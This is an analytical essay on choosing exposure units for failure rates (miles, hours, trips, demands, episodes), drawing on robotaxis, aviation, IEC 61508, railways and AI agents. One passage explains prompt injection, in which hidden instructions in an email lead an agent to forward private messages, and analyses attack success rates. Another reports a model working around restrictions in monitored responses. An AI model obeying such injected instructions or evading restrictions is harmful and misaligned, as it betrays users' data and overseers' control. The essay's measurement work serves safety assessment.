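Human drivers' crash rates differ greatly between types of road. In *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis Using Police-Reported Crash Data*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023) counted the passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes in the United States in 2022. They found 4.10 crashed vehicles per million miles on surface streets (roads other than highways and interstates) and 3.43 on all roads. Subtracting the surface-street crashes and miles from the totals leaves a rate of about 1.3 on highways and interstates, less than a third of the rate on surface streets.

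Much of that gap disappears when the rates are per hour. If traffic averages 25 miles per hour on surface streets and 60 on freeways, the rates are about 103 and 81 crashed vehicles per million hours. For fatal crashes, the order can reverse. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), the fatal crash rate per mile in the 50 most populous urban areas is 2.3 times higher on surface streets than on freeways. At the same two speeds, freeway traffic covers 2.4 times as many miles in an hour, so its fatal crash rate per hour is slightly higher.

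An operator could therefore lower its crash rate per mile by expanding onto freeways, without improving its agent. Moving to another city could have a larger effect. Waymo found that on surface streets, drivers in Memphis were in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston.

Researchers usually deal with this by adjusting the human crash rate to match where the fleet drives. Suppose human drivers crash twice per million miles in a city's suburbs and eight times downtown. They do 90% of their driving in the suburbs, so their average is 2.6 crashes per million miles. A robotaxi fleet drives half of its miles downtown. Human drivers with that mix would crash five times per million miles, which is the fair benchmark for the fleet.

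*Dynamic Benchmarks* (2024) applied this kind of reweighting to more than 20 million miles driven by Waymo's cars in three counties. Matching locations raised the human crash rate by 10% to 47% in San Francisco, depending on crash severity, and by 12% to 20% in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix. In Los Angeles the change ranged from a 7% decrease to a 34% increase. The study could match the time of day only in San Francisco, where the effect ranged from a 2% decrease to a 16% increase.

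Better traffic data later let researchers match the human benchmark to Waymo's driving times in four counties. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues analyzed 127 million miles of Waymo's driving in *Do time of day and day of week matter*. They found that human crash rates on surface streets peaked between midnight and 4 a.m., at two to six times the overall average. People do 1.5% of their driving in those hours, according to Waymo, while the company's fleet does about four times that share. Matching both place and time raised the human benchmark by a factor of 1.41 to 1.71.

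All three of these studies of place and time involve Waymo's data or staff, and a higher human benchmark makes the company's cars look better. The adjustment for place is easy to defend, because a crowded street is harder for any driver, but the adjustment for time is more debatable. Human drivers crash more at night partly because some of them are drunk or tired, and a robotaxi is neither. The adjusted benchmark is right for estimating how many crashes human drivers would have had on those miles, but it exaggerates how difficult the miles were for a sober and alert driver.

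### One operator's denominator

Waymo's safety web page covers 271.3 million "rider-only" miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the car, through June 2026. The company counts its vehicles that were in a crash of a given severity, regardless of fault, and divides by these miles.

The human benchmark on the page excludes freeways and covers only passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates. Waymo divides each area into small map cells and weights the human crash rate by where its own cars drive. It does not adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. It raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that are not reported to the police.

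A company records how often its own cars crash, so the human rate used for comparison should count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. In 2022, the 5.9 million police-reported crashes in the United States involved 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Scanlon and colleagues identified five earlier publications that compared human crashes with automated vehicles' crash involvements, a mismatch that makes human drivers look safer than they are.

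Counting injured people per mile causes a different problem, because the rate falls as a fleet grows even if every car crashes as often as before. The cars in a larger fleet collide with each other more often, and each such collision counts as a crash for two fleet cars but injures no more people than a collision with someone outside the fleet.

Waymo also prefers crashes per mile to miles per crash, because equal increases in miles per crash can prevent different numbers of crashes. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash prevents two crashes in every million miles, while the same increase from 750,000 to a million prevents only a third of a crash in every million miles.

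Teoh and colleagues point out that cars in "rider-only" operation were often completely empty, and they use the term "driverless operation" instead. Empty miles weaken the argument that distance measures the service delivered. If a fleet drives 40% of its miles without passengers, one crash per million miles driven is 1.67 crashes per million miles with passengers. A private car has at least a driver in it on every mile.

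Waymo addresses the related worry that empty seats might hide injuries by noting that its injury count includes people outside its cars and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. This is a good reason to trust the crash counts, but it leaves open which miles to include in the denominator.

### Interventions per mile

Crashes are rare while a human supervisor is still on board, and companies have often reported interventions (also called disengagements) instead. An intervention may prevent a crash, or it may happen only because the supervisor was nervous.

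Suppose a supervisor takes control from the agent 100 times in 100,000 miles, and five of those interventions prevent crashes. The company then tells the supervisor to wait longer before acting. Interventions fall to 20 over the same distance, but one of the five dangerous situations now ends in a crash. The intervention rate has improved fivefold and crashes have risen from zero to one, although the agent has not changed.

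Zhao and colleagues argue that using disengagements per mile as a measure of safety is wrong and potentially dangerous, partly because it would give developers an incentive to improve that number instead of safety. They add that improving the agent can make its supervisor less able to step in when needed, because people pay less attention when they trust the car.

Crash rates per mile from supervised tests have a similar defect. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* reports 15 crashes per million test miles for Waymo and 67 for Cruise, another robotaxi company. According to the paper, such rates do not reflect the true performance of the automated systems, because human operators were still intervening. To estimate the agent's own crash rate from interventions, a company would have to work out what would have happened each time if the supervisor had done nothing.

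### Dangers that come once per journey

Take-off, landing and parking happen once per journey, however long it is, and so do a robotaxi's pick-up and drop-off, when an opening door can hit a cyclist. If such dangers cause a crashes per trip and the driving in between causes b crashes per mile, a trip of L miles has an expected

a + bL

crashes. Dividing by L gives a/L + b per mile, so the rate per mile falls as trips get longer, while the rate per trip rises.

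Let a be two crashes per million trips and b be one crash per million miles.

| Trip length | Crashes per million trips | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 2 miles | 4 | 2 |
| 20 miles | 22 | 1.1 |

A company with records for both trip lengths can separate the two sources of danger. The longer trips are 18 miles longer and have 18 more crashes per million trips, so driving adds one crash per million miles. Subtracting the driving risk from either row leaves two crashes per million trips. The company can use both numbers to predict the risk of a ten-mile trip. The rate per trip or per mile from two-mile trips alone would give the wrong prediction.

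Airline accident rates are mostly given per trip. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports them per million flights. Boeing uses departures because, according to *Boeing Annual Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents*, accidents correlate more strongly with departures. The Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) counts 101 airliner accidents in 2025, of which 38 happened during approach or landing, 20 on the ground and 13 during takeoff or initial climb. The other 30 happened en route, so b is not zero for aircraft either.

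Ladkin (2019), in *Failure Modes in ML*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, argues that risk assessment should generally use time. He makes an exception for aviation because the most critical phases occur just once per flight, with almost the same exposure each time. Car trips vary much more, since one ten-mile trip may include two left turns across traffic and another twenty. Counting trips therefore measures exposure less well for cars than for airliners.

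### The same risk per trip and over a lifetime

Passengers also make decisions trip by trip, and a risk stated per trip can look too small to matter. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident probabilities and seat belt usage*, tested whether considering the risk over a longer period would change people's minds about seat belts, which few American motorists wore at the time.

Slovic and colleagues estimated that one in 3.5 million person-trips by car ended in a death and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. An average American made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 in 50 years. Treating the trips as independent, they calculated a lifetime probability of about 1% for death and 33% for at least one disabling injury.

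The researchers recruited 79 people, mostly students, through an advertisement in the University of Oregon newspaper. They randomly assigned each person to see the probabilities either per trip or over a lifetime of 40,000 trips. In the single-trip group, 4 of the 41 people, about 10%, thought the information would change their use of seat belts. In the lifetime group, 39% expected to wear them more. Support for a law requiring belts or airbags was 54% in the single-trip group and 78% in the lifetime group.

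The experiment did not isolate the effect of the unit, because Slovic and colleagues also told the single-trip group that the risk was too small to make seat belts necessary, and told the lifetime group that it was high enough to make them important. Some of the difference between the groups may come from these arguments. The participants also reported only what they expected to do, and the researchers warned that repeated safe trips might gradually eliminate the effect.

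Their earlier work on insurance suggests why the unit might matter. In a farm management game, players could insure against hazards that all had the same expected loss. Only 33% insured against a ruinous loss with a probability of 0.002, while 73% insured against a small loss with a probability of 0.25. A loss is more likely over a longer period, and in their laboratory experiments, considering a longer period made people more willing to buy insurance.

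Later research on seat belts put more weight on habit than on calculations of risk. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why People Buckle Up in Cars, But Not in Cabs* describes a study by Şimşekoğlu and Lajunen, who concluded that campaigns should make belt use habitual so that people no longer decide on each trip. The article also suggests that people may skip the belt in a cab because a short urban ride does not seem very risky. This explanation fits the 1978 account of how people think about single trips, but it does not show that quoting a lifetime risk makes anyone buckle up.

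A robotaxi company faces the same choice of wording. If its cars crash once per million miles and each ride is five miles long, there is one crash per 200,000 rides. At that rate, a passenger who takes two rides a day for 50 years has a 17% chance of being in at least one crash.

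## The case for counting by the demand or the decision

An airbag can go 100,000 miles before a crash requires it to inflate. Its failures per mile depend mostly on how often the car crashes. The driver needs to know the chance that it won't inflate in a crash, which is its failure probability per demand.

The same argument applies to an agent that does harm only through certain choices. An office assistant can destroy a file only when it deletes or overwrites something, so its exposure to that failure should be counted by those actions and not by the hours it spends reading documents.

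Counting by the demand can also make testing much faster. Suppose engineers want to show that a shutdown system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. A system at that limit has a 5% chance of handling 3,000 demands without a failure, so 3,000 successes in a row are good evidence that the system is better than the limit. A plant with one demand a year would take 3,000 years to produce that many, but a test rig that simulates one demand a minute would take about two days.

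The simulated demands have to resemble the real ones. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes the standard procedure, in which testers draw demands at random from the operational profile, the mix of demands expected in service, and usually require the software to handle all of them. If it fails on one, testers can fix the fault and restart the count from zero. But according to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume that the fix changed nothing. Even that assumption may be too optimistic for a learned agent, because retraining it to remove one fault can make it fail on demands it used to handle.

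### Two scales in one standard

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. It defines each level on two scales, the average probability of a dangerous failure on demand (PFDavg) and the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH).

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand (PFDavg) | Dangerous failures per hour (PFH) |
|---|---|---|
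| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The per-demand scale is for functions in low-demand mode, which have to act no more than once a year. The hourly scale covers high-demand mode, in which demands come more often, and continuous mode, in which the function keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation. Lundteigen and Rausand explain why there are two scales in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*. A function that rarely has to act can be broken for months without hurting anyone, so the important number is the chance that it is broken when a demand arrives. For a function that acts all the time, the important number is how often it fails, because a dangerous failure can lead directly to an accident.

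Using the wrong scale can make a very unreliable system look very reliable. Suppose a driving agent fails on slightly more than 1 in 100,000 steering commands. If each command counted as a demand, the agent would fall into the SIL 4 band, even though at ten commands a second it would fail about every 2.8 hours.

Lundteigen and Rausand question why the boundary lies at one demand a year. Part of the answer may be that each limit per demand is 10,000 times the corresponding limit per hour, and 10,000 hours is about 14 months. If demands come once every 10,000 hours, a function that fails on 1 demand in 100 fails once in a million hours, so it falls at the same point on both scales. At other demand frequencies, the scales can give different levels.

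### The flare drum

IEC 61511, the related standard for the process industries, permits either scale for high-demand functions but does not explain how to choose between them. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) and the research institute SINTEF, examine the consequences of that choice in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*.

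Their example is a flare drum, a vessel that receives gas when part of a plant has to release pressure. Two to five times a year, the pressure in the drum reaches a set point. A sensor, a logic unit and a valve must then open the outlet so the gas can flow out and burn. If they fail, a mechanical device should open at a slightly higher pressure.

The outlet may stay closed when it should open at most once in 10,000 years. The example's numbers imply that the mechanical device fails 1 time in 100, so the valve system may fail to open at most once in 100 years. Its failures follow a simple rule:

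failures to open per year = demands per year × probability of failure per demand.

The permitted probability of failure per demand is therefore 0.01 divided by the number of demands per year. The hourly limit is 0.01 divided by the 8,760 hours in a year, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, however often demands occur.

| Demands per year | Permitted failures per demand | Level required | Permitted failures per hour | Level required |
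|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10⁻³ | SIL 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| 5 | 2 × 10⁻³ | SIL 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| 10 | 10⁻³ | SIL 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| 20 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |

The level affects the design because IEC 61511 requires a high-demand function to keep working after one hardware fault at SIL 2 but not at SIL 1. The valve system in the example has no backup parts, so it would meet this requirement if rated on the hourly scale but not if rated on the per-demand scale.

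The hourly scale is also stricter because more frequent testing does not lower the hourly failure rate. In the example, the failure rates for the sensor, logic unit and valve add up to 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 3.6 times the hourly limit. Testing does help on the per-demand scale, because the average chance that the system is already broken is half the failure rate times the interval between tests. A test every 2,439 hours is enough for two demands a year, but with 20 demands the plant would have to test every 244 hours, or 36 times a year.

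If the outlet were allowed to stay closed only once in 100,000 years, a plant with 20 demands a year would have to run 359 tests a year. Lundteigen and colleagues consider this unrealistic, partly because so many tests would wear out the equipment. They suggest that plants also count successful responses to real demands as tests.

Their suggestion makes sense because the multiplication rule overestimates failures when demands are much more frequent than tests. With 20 demands and one test a year, the rule predicts 0.36 failures to open per year, although the system breaks down only 0.036 times a year. The rule assumes that a broken valve keeps failing at every demand until the next scheduled test, but operators would presumably notice the first failure and repair the valve.

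### Broken equipment and wrong answers

Ladkin argues in *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* that PFDavg is a different quantity from the probability that software fails on a demand. The standard defines PFDavg as mean unavailability, which is the average chance that a function is unable to act when a demand occurs. A valve that has rusted shut, for example, is unavailable. A program that restarts before each demand is always available, so its PFDavg is zero, but its probability of failure per demand is above zero because it can still respond wrongly.

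The standard's definition of PFDavg is broader than this argument implies. Ladkin quotes a note to the definition that also includes failures caused by the demands themselves. A program's wrong response to an unusual input could arguably count as such a failure. Ladkin finds no such mismatch on the hourly scale, where PFH is exactly the constant rate λ of a Poisson process.

Routine maintenance tests reduce unavailability but do not correct wrong answers. With weekly tests, the warehouse robot's stop program is down 0.84% of the time on average. Suppose its trained detector also misses 2% of the people who step in front of the robot. The program then fails to stop the robot on about 2.8% of demands. Daily tests would reduce the downtime to 0.12%, but the program would still fail on 2.1% of demands.

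### Decision frequency

Suppose a robot arm receives 50 commands a second and swings dangerously once in 1,000 hours, or once per 180 million commands. If the designer doubles the command frequency and the arm swings dangerously as often as before, the rate per command halves, but people near the arm are no safer. To keep the permitted hourly risk the same, a regulator would have to halve the permitted rate per command.

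The result also depends on whether engineers count swings or bad commands. If each swing lasts half a second, it contains 25 bad commands at the lower frequency and 50 at the higher one. The share of bad commands is about 1 in 7 million at both frequencies. An engineer who treated those commands as independent failures would expect 25 dangerous swings in 1,000 hours at the lower frequency, instead of one.

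*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model that allows for such clusters. One parameter is the chance that an execution of the software fails, and another is the chance that it fails if the previous execution did. For the arm at 50 commands a second, the second parameter would be 0.96, because 24 of the 25 bad commands in each swing are followed by another.

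### Dilution by trivial decisions

Most of an agent's decisions may be unable to cause the failure being counted. Suppose an office agent completes 500 tasks, makes 1,000 tool calls in each, and wrongly deletes one important file. Its failure rate is one in 500,000 calls, or 2 × 10⁻⁶ per call. If each task includes two deletions, the rate is also one in 1,000 deletions, or 10⁻³ per deletion.

The rate per deletion is more useful to someone deciding whether the agent should ask for permission before deleting a file. It is also less likely to fall when the agent has not improved. If an update makes the agent read twice as many documents before it acts, the number of calls per task might rise to nearly 2,000. The rate per call would then fall by almost half, even if the agent deleted the wrong file just as often.

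Neither rate is precise, because both rest on a single failure. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) recommends a more cautious estimate for safety work, which adds one to the number of failures and two to the number of demands. For the deletions this gives 2/1,002, about twice the simple estimate. The formula also never gives zero, even when no failure has occurred yet.

A deletion is one example of a safety-critical opportunity, a decision at which a catastrophic action is possible. A study called GHOST measures exposure by counting these opportunities. Aviation's exception for failures confined to one phase of flight addresses a similar problem, in which uneventful hours lower the failure rate.

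Data from real use suggest that the dilution is large. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. If only irreversible actions could cause serious harm, the failure rate per irreversible action would be 125 times the rate per call.

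That factor of 125 is only a rough guide. Anthropic's model Claude classified the calls, and the company could not tell whether some of them were simulations. Tasks with many calls, such as software projects with repeated file edits, also made up a disproportionate share of the sample. Irreversibility is also an imperfect sign of danger, since an email to a customer cannot be undone but is usually harmless.

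Irreversible actions still deserve their own count, because an agent cannot correct them later. *POLAR* (2026) argues that the most dangerous failure of a tool-using agent is an action that nobody can undo, and that a single mistaken call can cause one. It proposes a gate that checks each call before it takes effect and blocks any call without an acceptable way to reverse it. The natural measure of such a gate's failure is the share of dangerous calls it lets through.

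### One attempt and many attempts

Some demands come from people who want the agent to fail. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in material the agent will read, such as an email telling it to forward private messages. A developer can report the chance that one attempt succeeds or the chance that at least one of many does.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a language model released in September, gives attack success rates for both single and repeated attempts. The security company Gray Swan tested the model in 37 scenarios with attacks taken from public competitions. The attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. For the older Claude Fable 5, the figures were 0.6%, 4.9% and 6.5%.

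An attacker's success rate rises with more attempts, but not necessarily as the Bernoulli formula implies. If every attempt against Fable 5 had an independent 0.6% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 8.6% of the time, compared with the reported 6.5%. A likely reason for the difference is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an agent resists every attack in 90 of 100 scenarios and gives in to half of the attacks in the other ten. One attempt in a random scenario succeeds 5% of the time. With 15 attempts in the same scenario, at least one succeeds almost 10% of the time, far less than the 54% the formula gives, because the extra attempts achieve nothing in the 90 resistant scenarios.

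Another Gray Swan test shows this concentration more clearly. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, and 9.26% of its attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. If all attempts had been equally likely to succeed, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in every scenario. It did so in 31 and failed all 200 times in the other nine. These results reflect Anthropic's product more than its new model, because a safety filter rerouted about 95% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

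The choice of unit can even change which model looks safer. The attacker again had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios where the agent operated a computer through its screen. The results below were measured without Anthropic's additional protection against prompt injection.

| Model (with extended reasoning) | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 of 2,800 (0.07%) | 2 of 14 (14%) |
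| Claude Opus 5 | 5 of 2,800 (0.18%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |

Fable 5.1 did better per attempt, but Opus 5 did better per scenario because all five successes against it came in the same scenario. With so few successes, neither difference is good evidence that one model is safer.

The rate for one attempt suits a user whose agent occasionally comes across a malicious web page, while the rate for many attempts suits a company facing a determined attacker who can keep trying. The rate for many attempts may overstate even that danger, since Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and are more likely to be caught if they try repeatedly.

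### Defining and counting demands

Hours and miles are standard units, but someone has to define a demand before anyone can count it. The definition can be very broad. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives a whole flight as an example of one demand, although flight software responds to many inputs every second. A developer could also choose the definition that produces the lowest failure rate.

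Demands are also often harder to count than hours. Anthropic's internal monitoring found Fable 5.1 working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. Most of those responses may have involved no restriction that the model had reason to work around. If only 1% did, the model could have worked around restrictions in up to 1% of the cases where it had reason to. Calculating that rate would require Anthropic to record every such case, including those in which the model complied.

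Britain's railways show that an industry can overcome much of this difficulty. A train can pass a red signal without permission only if it approaches one, but analysts have often divided such incidents by the distance trains travel, because they lacked good counts of approaches to red signals and estimated them from surveys of drivers. Zhao, Stow and Harrison (2016), in *Estimating the frequency of trains approaching red signals*, instead combined public data feeds that record when trains move and when signals change. Of about 1.8 million approaches over three months, 3.3% were to red signals.

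Even with automatic counting, the definition of a demand remains open. The 3.3% excludes another 5.25% of approaches, in which the signal was red at first but cleared before the train stopped. Including them would multiply the number of demands by 2.6 and, for the same incidents, divide the failure rate per demand by 2.6. Both definitions are defensible, because the driver had to respond to a red signal in all of these cases but had to stop the train in only some of them.

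The counts also have gaps and errors. When the researchers rode in drivers' cabs and recorded 118 signals, their program classified 112 of the approaches correctly. According to Rail Technical Strategy's *Data fusion tells us the number of signals approached at red*, the data cover about half of train movements in Great Britain. The data are still a much better basis than driver surveys, and the industry body RSSB now offers the method as the *Red Aspect Approaches to Signals (RAATS) Toolkit* (2023).

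Software agents should be easier to monitor than trains, because their developers can log every tool call. Before testing begins, a developer could list the calls that delete files, send payments or change access rights, and then count them automatically. Fixing the list in advance would prevent the developer from choosing a flattering definition after seeing the failures. The list would need regular updates. *POLAR*'s gate needs similar upkeep, because someone has to describe each new set of tools before the gate can assess them.

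A harder problem is that an agent can create its own demands. The pressure in the flare drum comes from the plant, whatever the condition of the valve, but an office agent decides how often to delete files. Suppose agent A makes two deletions per task and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong, while agent B makes 20 and gets 1 in 2,000 wrong. B has half A's error rate per deletion, but it makes one bad deletion in every 100 tasks, compared with one in 500 for A, so its users lose files five times as often. Similarly, a car that follows other vehicles too closely can handle most of the resulting emergencies well and still crash more often than one that keeps its distance.

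Developers can deal with this by reporting how many critical decisions the agent makes per task and what fraction it gets wrong. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of failures per task, just as multiplying demand rate by failure probability gives how often the flare valve fails to open. Reporting both also helps developers choose a remedy. Agent A needs better judgement about which files to delete, while agent B could reduce its losses most easily by deleting less.

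Some harm has no single critical decision behind it. An agent might make a folder public for a good reason and, 50 calls later, save a list of passwords there. Each call could look routine to a reviewer who saw only that call, and neither would appear on a list of dangerous actions. Anthropic's study of tool calls had this limitation, because Anthropic analysed most customers' calls one at a time and could not reconstruct the sequences they belonged to.

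## The case for counting by the episode, and why many agents have no natural episode length

Counting by the episode avoids the problem of the leaked passwords, because nobody has to decide which call caused the leak. If a leak happens anywhere in the episode, the whole episode counts as one failure.

Counting by the episode has the same advantage for any failure with an early cause. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, point out that a player about to lose a point in the video game Pong often cannot prevent it, because the critical error came hundreds of frames earlier. Anyone counting failures per frame would have to blame one of those frames. The last frame before the lost point is the easiest to identify, but by then no action could have prevented the loss.

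*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calls a state irrecoverable if every possible sequence of actions from it leads to an accident. For example, a car may not yet have hit a pedestrian but already be too close to stop. The paper assumes that the accident follows within a fixed number of steps. For a car, this is at most the number of steps it takes to brake to a halt, which is 30 if the car makes ten decisions a second and needs three seconds to stop. An episode much longer than that will usually contain both the mistake and the crash.

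Users often care about the whole episode, too. Someone who sends a drone to inspect a bridge wants to know the chance that it comes back undamaged, however many motor commands the flight takes. Counting by the episode also fits reinforcement learning, because a designer can add up failures over the same episode as rewards and limit the total number of failures.

The weakness of counting by the episode is that someone has to decide where an episode ends. Suppose a delivery robot hits something on one in 1,000 round trips. If its operator starts logging the way out and the way back as separate missions, the rate falls to about one in 2,000 even though the robot is no safer.

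### Three formal targets

Researchers have expressed "failures per episode" as three different mathematical targets. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the probability of reaching a failure state within k steps. Write F(s, k) for this probability when the agent starts in state s. It is 1 if s is already a failure state, and 0 if s is safe and no steps remain. In all other cases,

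F(s, k) = Σ P(s, s′) · F(s′, k − 1),

where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ in one step, and the sum covers every possible next state s′.

Suppose a robot on a platform has a 1% chance at each step of straying onto a ledge. From the ledge, it has a 10% chance of falling on the next step and otherwise steps back onto the platform. If it starts on the platform, its chance of falling is zero within one step, 0.1% within two steps and about 0.2% within three. If it starts on the ledge, its chance of falling is 10% within one step.

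The probability of failure per episode depends on where episodes start as well as on how long they last. Bacci and Parker look for the starting states from which this probability stays below a chosen threshold, and for its highest value across a given set of starting states. They calculate upper bounds on it for neural-network controllers on two standard problems, a pole balanced on a cart and a pendulum, when some of the controller's actions fail to execute.

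If k grows without limit, F becomes the chance of ever reaching a failure state. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write the corresponding target as

Pr(eventual failure) ≤ δ,

where δ is the acceptable risk. Their examples include a spacecraft that crashes on landing and a legged robot that falls over.

This target works for the spacecraft because landing ends the danger. If at each step of its descent it crashes with probability 10⁻⁵ and lands safely with probability 10⁻³, its chance of eventually crashing is 10⁻⁵ divided by the sum of the two, or about 1%. A robot that walks indefinitely with a constant 10⁻⁵ chance of falling at each step is certain to fall eventually, and so is one with a thousandth of that chance. Either robot could meet a target below 1 only if its chance of falling at each step shrank toward zero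 over time.

Kushwaha and colleagues describe a limit on expected cumulative cost as the most common target:

J = E[Σ γᵗ · c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

Here c(sₜ, aₜ) is the cost of taking action aₜ in state sₜ, d is the limit, and E is the average over many runs. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, except at γ = 1, where every step counts equally. Many algorithms maximize reward under such a limit.

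### When an expected cost is a probability

In general, J is an average cost and can be greater than 1. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) choose a setting in which J is exactly the probability that an episode contains a failure. A failure has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, costs are summed without discounting, and the episode ends at the first failure. Each episode's total cost is therefore 1 or 0, so the average is the share of episodes that fail.

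If an episode continues after a failure, J counts failures rather than failed episodes, so it can only overstate the probability of failure, as the union bound does. Discounting has the opposite effect, because at γ = 0.99 a failure at step 500 adds 0.0066 to the total instead of 1. Kushwaha and colleagues write that a cost of 0 or 1 makes J "essentially" the discounted probability of failure. For late failures, the discounted probability can be more than a hundred times smaller than the true probability.

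### Where episodes end

Some episodes end with an event such as a landing, a checkmate or a crash, while others end because a researcher set a time limit. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes tasks that last a fixed time from tasks that could go on indefinitely, for which a limit only helps with training. It helps because frequent resets to new starting states show the agent more varied situations than one long run would.

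A time limit can change how dangerously an agent behaves. In one of Pardo and colleagues' simulations, a car is stuck behind a slow queue, nine slots from its exit. At each step it can stay in the queue, with a 50% chance of moving up a slot, or overtake, with an 80% chance of moving up and a 10% chance of a collision. It earns a reward only for reaching the exit in time.

Suppose the car is one slot from the exit. Overtaking succeeds 80% of the time and causes a collision 10% of the time, and we assume it leaves the car in place the other 10%. Waiting succeeds 50% of the time. With one step left, the agent should overtake, which carries a 10% risk of collision. With two steps left, it should wait first and overtake only if it has to, which succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 88% for overtaking straight away. The risk of collision is then 5%. With no deadline or discounting, the car could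 stay in the queue and never collide. Its crash rate per episode therefore depends on the time limit as well as on the agent's skill.

A time limit can also exclude a failure that would occur just after it. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot, Hopper, to travel as far as possible in 300 steps. When the agent knew how much time remained, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end. It would have fallen if the simulation had continued, but a count of falls within 300 steps would not include that fall.

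For tasks without a real deadline, Pardo and colleagues recommend that the learning algorithm treat a timeout as an interruption and add an estimate of the reward that would have followed. With this change, a Hopper agent trained in episodes of 200 steps then hopped for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

The length of a training episode may thus have little to do with how long the agent will work. If Hopper fell in one of every 5,000 training episodes of 200 steps, it would fall once per million steps on average and have a 63% chance of falling during a two-hour run.

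Some tasks have no ending. In another of Pardo and colleagues' simulations, the agent pushes a cube to a target, and a new target appears each time it succeeds. They used episodes of 50 steps for training and 1,000 steps for evaluation. A failure rate per evaluation episode would cover 20 times as many steps as one per training episode.

Resets can hide failures that take time to develop. If testers recharge a cleaning robot and tidy its room every ten minutes, they will never see it stop on the stairs with a flat battery. What counts as a reset also varies. In the experiments by Saunders and colleagues, the Space Invaders software ended an episode whenever the player lost a life, although the game continued, so a game with three lives could count as three episodes.

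### A fixed length and a cost limit

Researchers can make agents comparable by giving every episode the same length. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated tasks for measuring whether agents respect safety limits while they learn. The accompanying paper, Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes robots that have to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding dangerous areas and fragile objects. Each step with an unsafe interaction counts as 1, whatever the interaction was.

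In their experiments, every episode lasted 1,000 steps and the limit was an expected cost of 25 per episode. That is 0.025 per step, or one unsafe step in 40. Ray and colleagues give the general conversion as

average cost per step × average episode length ≤ d.

The same limit of 25 would be ten times as strict per step if episodes lasted 10,000 steps instead of 1,000. It is also far too high for catastrophes, because an agent that killed someone at one step in 40 would satisfy it in a 1,000-step episode.

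Very different agents can have the same average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. Suppose agent A brushes against a vase at 25 separate steps in every episode, while agent B completes 39 episodes without an unsafe step, then spends all 1,000 steps of the fortieth inside a dangerous area. Every one of A's episodes contains an incident, but only 2.5% of B's do.

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) criticizes expected cost for treating rare severe events like frequent mild ones, and proposes a measure based on how many unsafe steps occur in a row. This measure would distinguish A, whose incidents last one step each, from B, whose incident lasts 1,000. It would not help with a catastrophe that takes a single step, such as knocking someone down the stairs, so the designer has to give that event a much higher cost or its own limit.

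### Catastrophes per frame and per game

Saunders and colleagues reported one failure rate in two units. They wanted an agent to learn Atari games without any catastrophes, so a person watched it for the first few hours and blocked dangerous actions. A neural network trained on that person's decisions then took over. In Pong, they defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the real game but easy to recognize.

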